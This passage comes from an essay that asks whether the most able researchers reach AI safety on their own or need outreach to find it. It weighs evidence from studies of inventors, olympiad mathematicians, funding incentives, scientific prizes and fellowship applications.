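total value of their inventions ∝ λ × (1 − τ)^(β − 1)

Bell and colleagues estimate from inventors' actual incomes that β is about 1.26. If the differences in income come entirely from ability, a 40% tax reduces the number of inventors by 48% compared with no tax, but reduces the value of their inventions by only 12.5%. The people who leave are those just above the cut-off, because a star inventor would still earn far more from inventing than from the other job. For the same reason, a tax cut or a modest bonus attracts only people who were nearly indifferent between the two careers.

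If luck accounts for most of the differences instead, small incentives still do little, because most of the extra money would go to people who had already become rich, and the prospect of it would hardly affect their choice beforehand. But this depends on how people feel about risk. When luck accounts for 90% of the skew, a 40% tax reduces the value of inventions by 9.4% if people have a common degree of risk aversion, and by 70.5% if they don't mind risk at all.

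Exposure works differently because λ multiplies both the number of inventors and the total value of what they invent. If the share of people with exposure doubles from 10% to 20%, both double. The newcomers include the same proportion of stars as the existing inventors. The argument for broad outreach in AI safety is similar.

The researchers stress that these predictions come from a simplified model, and that they have no direct evidence of what either policy would do. They also leave open how anyone could increase exposure at a reasonable cost.

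The model also assumes that exposure is unrelated to ability. People who expect the best researchers to enter AI safety unaided would deny this. Bell and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that groups with less exposure, such as girls and poorer children, seem no less able to invent. The evidence is strong for girls, whose third-grade scores were almost the same as boys'. It is weaker for poorer children, who already scored well below richer ones in third grade. The researchers estimate nearly equal ability for rich and poor children only by extending the trend in scores back to birth. Even if ability is the same across groups, the most curious children within each group may still be the most likely to seek out an inventor or a book about inventions.

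The prediction about stars depends heavily on this assumption. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people, ten of whom would produce 100 units each and the rest one unit each, and suppose all of them would become inventors if they had exposure. If everyone has a 10% chance of exposure, their expected output is 199 units, and doubling exposure adds another 199. But suppose the ten have a 90% chance and the others about 9%, so that the same number of people have exposure. Expected output is then 991 units. A programme that reached a random ninth of the people without exposure would again double the number of inventors, but it would add only about 111 units, or 11%.

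### Whether the best get through anyway

The patent data allow a partial test of whether exceptional people need exposure to become inventors. Bell and colleagues found that inventors who were women, came from poorer families, or were Black or Hispanic were no more likely than others to have highly cited patents, so these groups were as under-represented among highly cited inventors as among inventors in general. If exceptional people became inventors whatever their surroundings and everyone else needed exposure, groups with little exposure would produce few inventors, but unusually good ones.

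This is some of the best evidence against the idea that exceptional people find their field regardless of exposure, but it has several weaknesses. "Highly cited" here means the top 5% of inventors born in the same year, a much larger group than the handful of people Ngo has in mind. The comparison by race covers only the 452 inventors in the New York data. And if women or poorer people face discrimination after they become inventors, their work may receive fewer citations than it deserves, which would hide that they were an unusually able group.

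The evidence on university scientists is more mixed. In *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024) traced 46,139 academics who worked at US universities between 1900 and 1969 to their childhood homes in the census. Fewer than 5% came from the poorest fifth of families, and about half came from the richest fifth. In the six sciences for which the team had publication records, academics from poorer families published as much on average as the others, but were more likely both to publish nothing and to be in the top 1% by number of publications.

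The large number at the top would make sense if mainly the most able poor children became academics, but the large number who published nothing is harder to explain that way. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that academics from poorer families took on more unusual research, which either succeeded spectacularly or failed. These academics' papers were more likely to introduce new scientific terms, for example.

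But these academics also received fewer citations than colleagues from richer families, and they were less likely to win a Nobel Prize, even with similar publication and citation records. *Inequality in Science*, by Airoldi and Moser, found a similar bias in recognition among scientists listed in a 1921 directory. Those from richer families had 38% higher odds of becoming stars. If a scientist's background affects how much colleagues admire their work, the people a field admires most may not be its best, which is another reason to be cautious about personal lists of impressive researchers.

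Nobel laureates tend to come from high-income, well-educated families. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024), in *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, identified the fathers' occupations for 715 of the 739 people who won a science or economics prize between 1901 and 2023. Judging by occupation, the average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income in his country and the 90th for education. The average income percentile would also be 87 if every laureate came from the richest 26% of families, spread evenly among them. If talent is equally common in all families, about three-quarters of the people who could have reached this level never did.

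Many laureates' fathers were professors, doctors or scientists. These occupations were at least 100 times as common among the fathers as in the population, while business owners were only 2.5 times as common. This difference would make sense if contact with science mattered more than money, but many business owners were not rich, and scientists' children may also inherit some of their parents' ability. Novosad and colleagues accept that genes could explain part of the pattern and that some of the missing people may have done valuable work elsewhere, but they doubt that such explanations account for all of it.

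### Olympiad contestants who left mathematics

Lack of exposure can't explain every loss of talent, because some people drop out of a subject after excelling at it. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Everyone at an olympiad attempts the same problems, so the researchers could compare contestants from different countries who had the same score.

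At equal scores, contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. About 22% of all contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, but those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to do so than equally successful contestants from high-income countries. They were also about half as likely to earn one at a top-ten university.

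These contestants were already among the most able young mathematicians in the world. A gold medallist with a mathematics doctorate is 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten university. The gap between rich and poor countries appears throughout the range of scores, including among the highest scorers.

Agarwal and Gaule expect the loss to be larger in the general population. Contestants from poor countries have already overcome bad schools and a lack of training, and exceptionally able people should be the most likely to overcome later obstacles. The gap they found is about a tenth as large as the one between inventors from rich and poor American families. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure different outcomes. Still, it supports a weak version of the unaided-entry view, in which ability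 helps people overcome obstacles but isn't always enough.

Many others never get the chance to compete. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists.

The researchers could not tell why contestants from poor countries did less mathematics. These contestants may have trained harder for the same score, so the score overstates their ability. They may have cared less about mathematics and entered the competition to win a university place. Or they may have faced weak universities at home and needed a job that paid sooner. According to a passage from an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, they were slightly more likely to take doctorates in other subjects, but this offset little of the difference. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation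 of International Math Talent* (2018) concludes that many of them vanish from view and that their talent is wasted. The evidence does not show that their talent is wasted, since someone researchers can't find online may still be doing valuable work.

Money seems to be part of the problem. According to an IMF article (2021), talented people are much more productive in the United States than in their home countries, many would like to move there but can't afford it, and scholarships could make a large difference. To see how much funding matters, researchers asked 610 recent olympiad contestants to choose between hypothetical university offers, some with funding and some without (Cato Institute). These contestants already knew about mathematics, just as Marius Hobbhahn had known about AI safety for years before a grant removed his last reason for waiting.

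### What a teacher can change

The closest parallel to AI safety outreach may be the work of teachers who run mathematics clubs and competitions in American schools. Most did not attend a selective college, and they are paid little or nothing for this work. In *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students*, Calaway (2024) asks whether ordinary mentors like these change what exceptional students do, or whether only a mentor of rare talent could.

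When a mentor started running competitions at a school, the number of its students among the country's top scorers rose by 248% for middle schools and 110% for high schools. Much of this increase came from finding students who were already able, because students can't become top scorers if nobody at their school organises the test. Calaway estimates that at high schools without a mentor, about 55% of the students who would excel in these competitions go unnoticed.

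Calaway then compared top scorers in middle school who went on to have a mentor in high school with those who didn't. Among students from the same middle school with similar national ranks, having a mentor raised the chance of taking a PhD by 2.2 percentage points and the chance of becoming a scientist or professor by 1.7 points. That is about two more researchers for every 100 exceptional students mentored, which is a small effect but inexpensive to achieve.

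Families who care more about mathematics might choose schools with mentors, which would exaggerate the effect. Calaway therefore also used the distance from each middle school to a high school with a mentor, which families have less control over. This gave larger but much less precise estimates. For example, a mentor raised the estimated chance of attending a selective university by 41 percentage points, compared with 5.7 under the simpler method. It is hard to believe that one teacher's club typically has so large an effect, but nothing in the results suggests that exceptional students are unaffected by ordinary encouragement.

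Some exceptional people don't look exceptional before they are exposed to a field. Agarwal and Gaule describe how Maryam Mirzakhani at first did badly in mathematics at her middle school in Tehran and preferred literature. After one poor test, she reportedly tore up the paper and said she was finished with the subject. Iran then started training camps and workshops for gifted students. She went on to win two olympiad gold medals and, in 2014, the Fields Medal. She was already at a school for gifted girls and might have returned to mathematics without the camps, but a recruiter who tested her at 12 would probably have passed her over.

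A field that recruited only medallists from the international science olympiads would get unusually promising people but miss most of those who later reach the top. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found that these medallists are ten times as likely to win a major science prize as undergraduates from the world's top ten universities. But only 5% of the prize winners were medallists, or 13% in mathematics.

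### When the material is already online

The trial of 620 gifted students mentioned earlier helps test whether the internet has solved the problem of exposure by letting any curious teenager find the best writing on almost any subject. Agarwal and Gaule gave half of the students a free 18-week online course in advanced mathematics, and the rest a textbook and a study plan covering the same material. Students in both groups could win $500 for doing well in a final exam.

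About half of the students offered the course hardly took part, and only 15% kept it up throughout. The researchers estimate that those who kept it up gained a lot. What the researchers knew about the students beforehand, including their ability, explained only about a tenth of the variation in who persisted. Students in capital cities and in countries with strong olympiad traditions gained more than others from the course, while students in remote places did not.

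These were among the most able and motivated mathematics students in their countries, and many still did very little with excellent free material. That counts against the idea that good writing on a website is enough to bring in everyone able to contribute. But the result is also discouraging for people who run courses, because the students who dropped out had been offered a course with teachers, and few outreach programmes can select their participants as strictly as this one.

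### How much of this applies to AI safety

Inventing and mathematics are established careers. A child in New Orleans who has never met an inventor still knows that inventors exist, and a gifted mathematician can find a degree course, a supervisor and a recognised job. AI safety had none of this for most of its history. Max Nadeau, for example, reached university worried about AI but unaware that anyone worked on the problem. Exposure might matter more in AI safety than in older sciences, though probably less than it did before the news regularly covered AI risk.

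Poverty holds back many young inventors and mathematicians, but it matters less for the students whom AI safety groups usually recruit. Bell and colleagues found that, at the ten colleges whose students are most likely to become inventors, 7.1% of students from the richest 1% of families became inventors, compared with 4.0% of those from families with below-median incomes. The gap is tenfold in the country as a whole but less than twofold at these colleges. The researchers estimate that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. A student group at Harvard is unlikely to have an effect on that scale, because its members have already overcome most of the obstacles behind the estimate.

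The children in the patent study also had much longer contact, spending years among inventors, while a typical Arkose call lasted 37 minutes. Whether a child meets an inventor depends largely on luck, because children don't choose their neighbours. But someone who finds LessWrong at 17 has usually gone looking for something like it, so exposure is much less likely to be unrelated to ability. Most of the inventors and olympiad contestants in these studies also grew up before the web was useful for finding such material, so the older results may overstate how isolated a curious person is today.

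The evidence on narrow patent classes may apply better. It shows that people with enough technical ability to invent something tended to work on whatever the people around them worked on. A machine learning student choosing between making models more capable and making them safer is in a similar position, and the dozen safety researchers from one college would fit the same pattern. But an inventor may not care much whether they work on amplifiers or antennas. Someone who has concluded that AI could kill everyone has a much stronger reason to seek out AI safety, even if none of their friends work in it.

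The model's conclusion about pay is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Star inventors ignore small changes in pay because inventing already earns them far more than the fixed wage they could get elsewhere. In AI, the wage outside safety research rises steeply with ability, and the people who would be best at safety research are often those AI companies would pay the most to make their models more capable. These people could be the closest to the cut-off between the two careers. If so, money might affect their choice more than anyone else's.

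## How far prestige, money and interesting problems draw the best

AI safety offers an important and interesting problem, rich funders and, by now, a fairly respectable name. People who think the best researchers need no recruiting usually argue that these attractions are enough to bring them in. Social scientists have measured how strongly similar attractions influence scientists in other fields, and have found that money matters less than one might expect.

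### What it takes to redirect a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets biomedical scientists propose almost any project, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses and publishes a request for applications on each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. An algorithm rated each request as similar to a scientist's earlier papers if both often used the same rare terms. Myers then examined which scientists applied to which requests, allowing for the competition each could expect.

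By this estimate, it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not far. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away, and the scientist would need about four times the money to find it equally attractive. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was closest to a funding request raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th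 percentile.

This is evidence against the idea that a well-funded field will fill up with established scientists by itself. If the same ratio held over longer distances, a move of two standard deviations would take 16 times the money, and a cryptographer or a condensed-matter physicist may have to move further than that. But the estimate may be too pessimistic for AI safety. A biomedical laboratory can't easily abandon pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000 each, whereas a theorist mostly has to change what they read. NIH staff also told Myers that they use the requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, often in areas that scientists had not been choosing. Some of the reluctance may therefore have been lack of interest, and scientists might be less reluctant to move to a problem they find exciting.

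But the scientists who pursued the targeted grants in Myers's study seem to have been more productive than those who applied for ordinary ones, perhaps by enough to more than repay the extra cost. In the 2018 draft, Myers had found costs and benefits about equal. So money may move few people, but they could be better than average.

The UK AI Security Institute's grants to professors averaged £450,000 in total, which is less than Myers's estimate for a single year. Unless theorists are much cheaper to redirect than biologists, the institute probably attracted mostly people whose work was already close to one of its problems. Still, someone had to notice that the economics of incentives bears on controlling AI systems, and describe the problem in a way that an economist would recognise. Myers's results suggest that restating a problem to bring it closer to a scientist's existing work may achieve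 more than offering a larger grant.

### What people lose by changing field

Scientists have good reason to stay in their field. Hill and co-authors found in 2025 that researchers who move between research communities have less success in publishing and receive fewer citations. The results are consistent with the explanation that these researchers leave behind expertise, contacts and a reputation. Eminent researchers have the most reputation to leave behind, but they often also have a permanent job that makes it safe to try a new field.

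Students have less to lose by changing subject. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined all 171,347 PhD applications to one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The team measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of millions of research abstracts. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, they found that a change of average distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a typical rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have the same effect.

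An exceptional student could easily overcome a penalty of that size, which slightly supports the view that the best can get in by themselves. But the data include only people who applied, so they leave out people outreach is meant to reach, such as a gifted chemist who never thought of changing subject. The team also sorted degrees into the subject categories of Web of Science, a database of publications, and these are too broad to capture many moves into AI safety. A physicist like Ryan Kidd would count as changing subject, but a computer scientist who takes up alignment may not.

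Xiang and colleagues also tested whether people who change subject include an unusual number of brilliant researchers. Those who had changed took longer to graduate and were no more likely than their classmates to be in the top fifth for citations. The evidence on publications was weak and inconsistent. The top fifth of a PhD cohort is a far larger group than the exceptional researchers at issue here, so the study can't rule out a few spectacular successes. But it gives recruiters some reason to doubt that searching distant fields is a good way to find them.

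One result suggests that personal contact helps. Applicants faced a penalty for changing subject, but a reference from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of it. This difference was not statistically significant on the team's main measure of distance, but it was on the other two. Applicants with such a reference had presumably often done some work in the field already, so the letter may explain only part of the difference, though a MATS mentor provides both the work and the letter.

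Insiders can also keep good people out. Economists who studied fields in which a star scientist had died young found that scientists from neighbouring fields then moved in, and that the newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The newcomers evidently found the problems interesting and could do excellent work on them, but they had stayed away while the star was alive, perhaps because the star's circle controlled the funding or had little patience with outside ideas. An interesting problem may not attract outsiders if the people already working on it seem unlikely to listen to them.

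### Prizes and star scientists

Recognition is associated with much larger movements of scientists. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, 11,539 topics in all across 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five from the same discipline that were not linked to a prize but had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including the numbers of newcomers and highly cited scientists.

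The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics the year after the prize. Ten years later they had 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists (the 5% most cited in their discipline). Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. Funding doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the number of NIH grants stayed flat after the prize for the 2,853 topics where Jin and colleagues could look them up. Topics grew most when the prize rewarded recent work.

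Jin and colleagues avoid saying that the prizes caused this growth. A prize committee might favour a topic that specialists can already see is about to take off, and ten years of past growth wouldn't reveal that. If the prizes did cause the growth, prestige attracts eminent scientists at least as strongly as it attracts everyone else. That would be good evidence that the best researchers come without outreach once a field is respected. But about 40% of the prizewinning topics failed to outgrow their matches. The eminent scientists were also moving between topics within a discipline, which is much easier than leaving for a small field with its own customs.

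Prizes may do less to attract researchers in computer science than in other fields. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule screened about 2,700 international prizes, ranked the 99 most prestigious and found that computer science has few of them for its size. The best known is the Turing Award, which Hinton and Bengio shared for work that made AI more capable. A new prize for safety research could become important fairly soon, since a third of today's top prizes were first awarded after 2000. But a prize founded to bring people into the field would be outreach by all but the narrowest definition.

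### From suspicion to a hot topic

AI safety had little prestige among academics until recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics used to dismiss alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Both spoke to Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Saphra says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that they have no shortage of students for it.

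These are two people's impressions, but professors' behavior since then is consistent with them. For example, leading economists applied for the UK institute's grants. Ten years earlier, few people in their position would have wanted the word "alignment" on a grant application.

Some professors seem to have followed their students into the field. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why researchers on language processing had taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. They wrote that students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." A professor who changed topic for these reasons would truthfully say that nobody had recruited them. But if the students had come through a reading group or a fellowship, outreach would have influenced the professor indirectly. Surveys that ask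 each person about their own influences would miss this.

AI safety's standing is still uneven. Much of its research appears on LessWrong, where academics also see posts on transhumanism and confident claims about how future AIs will reason. Krueger wrote in 2023 that such claims lead some established researchers to think the people there know much less than they think they do. Krueger had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. An excellent researcher who follows only the main conferences would have seen little of their work, which may help explain why so many of the published researchers Arkose spoke to knew nothing about AI safety.

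Someone who does get interested may still struggle to find a place. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Another person with long experience of hiring in the field recalled four good recruits who had few of the usual signs of commitment to its aims. The recruiter thought that someone who didn't understand what made these applicants stand out would plausibly have rejected two or three of them. Exceptional outsiders are likely to have unusual records, so this problem may affect them more than other good candidates.

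Prestige also attaches to particular topics within a field, and not always to the most useful ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. If Hendrycks is right, many able people who entered AI safety during that surge chose the wrong problem because it was fashionable, as Yudkowsky predicted geniuses hired from elsewhere would.

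### Twenty times as many applicants

Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in the three years before Transformer's article, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. AI safety research fellowships generally accept fewer than 5% of applicants, and together they receive more applications in a year than there are people working in the field.

Some of this growth reflects how small MATS was when it ran its first cohorts in 2021 and 2022. Even so, the growth is the clearest sign that large numbers of people now seek out the field. The number of applications is a poor guide to whether the best researchers are among them, and nobody seems to have published figures on how the quality of applicants has changed.

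Suppose a fellowship with 100 places ranks its applicants by a noisy score. Exceptional applicants average two standard deviations above everyone else, and scores are equally spread within each group. The fellowship has 500 applicants at first, ten of them exceptional, and then applications rise twentyfold.

| Applicants | Exceptional applicants | Exceptional people among the 100 admitted |
|---|---|---|
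| 500 | 10 | about 9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 200 | about 55 |

In the last row, the field's new standing has attracted exceptional and ordinary people in equal proportion, and the fellowship admits six times as many exceptional people as before. In the middle row, the exceptional people were already applying, and only the number of ordinary applicants has grown. The fellowship then loses more than half of the exceptional people, because a fair number of the many ordinary applicants will score very well by luck. We would expect the middle row if the best people had always found the field on their own. In that case, the field's popularity would be making it worse at keeping them, and it would gain more from better selection or more places than from more publicity.

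Some of the six who miss out would get in elsewhere or apply again, but not all. One graduate of a selective programme for school students described spending six months reading career advice and applying unsuccessfully for fellowships. The graduate didn't claim to be exceptional, but an exceptional 19-year-old with no publications could easily have the same experience and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

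If thousands of people are already applying for too few places, another introductory course would mostly add to the number turned away. Outreach would then help only by bringing in people better than those the fellowships now admit, or by persuading someone with an unusual record to apply and making sure that a good judge reads the application.

### The same attractions elsewhere in AI

Money, prestige and interesting problems also draw people to capabilities research, usually more strongly than to safety. AI companies can pay their best staff millions of dollars a year. Transformer puts the average stipend for a computer science PhD at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Those staff are often well into their careers, but a talented graduate who could get either position faces a similar gap in pay.

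Suppose, with invented figures, that two people would each give up to $300,000 a year to work on safety. A nonprofit offers the first, a good engineer, $150,000, and an AI company offers $350,000. The engineer joins the nonprofit. The second person is exceptional, gets offers of $250,000 and $3 million, and joins the company despite caring just as much. Choosing the nonprofit would mean giving up $2.75 million a year, more than nine times what the engineer was willing to lose. Someone who already earns $250,000 may not value the extra millions very highly, so turning them down needn't take nine times the commitment. But nonprofits and universities will tend to lose their best people first, unlike in the model of inventors, where the stars were the last to leave.

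The companies also employ safety researchers, presumably on terms similar to those of their other technical staff. That lets the field compete for exceptional people, who also get to work with the newest models. Krueger says many researchers feel that studying such models requires working in industry, although some company staff report having little more access than academics do. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university can afford. The companies now offer experimentalists both the interesting problems and the money.

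These jobs can restrict what researchers work on. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything that might look bad, and that most of their comments concerned appearances rather than scientific merit. The employee said this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't let them publish. An exceptional researcher who joins such a team would count as entering AI safety without outreach, but may contribute less to it than they could have elsewhere.

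### Attention in the autumn of 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. If only a lack of awareness had kept senior researchers out, many should now be entering the field. There seems to be no count of how many have, and the published application figures mostly predate the surge. Two or three months is also little time to change fields for someone with a laboratory, students and grants that run for years. Hinton and Bengio took at least six years to act on arguments they had already heard, and they finally did so because of progress in AI rather than public concern.

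A senior researcher who becomes alarmed in 2026 could apply for a grant, hire a MATS graduate or join an existing research programme. Bengio largely lacked these options when he first heard the arguments, so researchers now should take less time to move into safety work. But most of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had already heard of AI safety and were working on other things, so more news coverage may not change the minds of people like them.

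On October 8, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It was addressed to people who already cared about the problem, so anyone who followed his advice would be changing employer rather than entering the field. The effect on safety would depend on what they had been doing. A researcher who had drifted into making models more capable would be almost as much of a gain as a new entrant, but one who had been testing unreleased models from the inside might be hard to replace. Most would also have to accept much lower pay and give up access to the newest systems, so their response will be a good test of how strongly pay and access hold the best people. Bengio evidently thought that such people might stay unless someone they respected asked them to leave, and his appeal was itself very targeted outreach.

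### Who built the money and the standing

Advocates helped create the attractions that now bring people to AI safety. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It and many of the field's other donors have close ties to effective altruism, which took up the subject when few others would. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing led them to join the field. Bostrom and Stuart Russell then brought the subject to academics who would never have read Yudkowsky. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment, so without these advocates an interested professor would have had few places to apply for funding.

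A student who applies for a fellowship in 2026 because the field is respectable and well funded may never have met a recruiter, and in that narrow sense has entered unaided. But the student's chance of entering this way, q in the earlier formula, is much higher than it would have been in 2010, in large part because of earlier advocacy. This doesn't by itself justify more outreach now, because the money and the institutions would survive if every introductory course closed.

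Outreach today could raise q for people who come later, though. A workshop that leads one respected professor to take alignment seriously might bring in that professor's best students for years, and none of them would name the workshop in a survey. Even a randomised trial would miss most of this effect, because the professor's example would influence students in both the outreach and control groups.

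AI safety could lose the respect of established scientists in a neighbouring discipline if broad recruiting sends many half-trained people into it. Those scientists are among the people the field most wants to attract. Language processing researchers have complained about an influx of eager interpretability trainees who ignore the mainstream literature and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.
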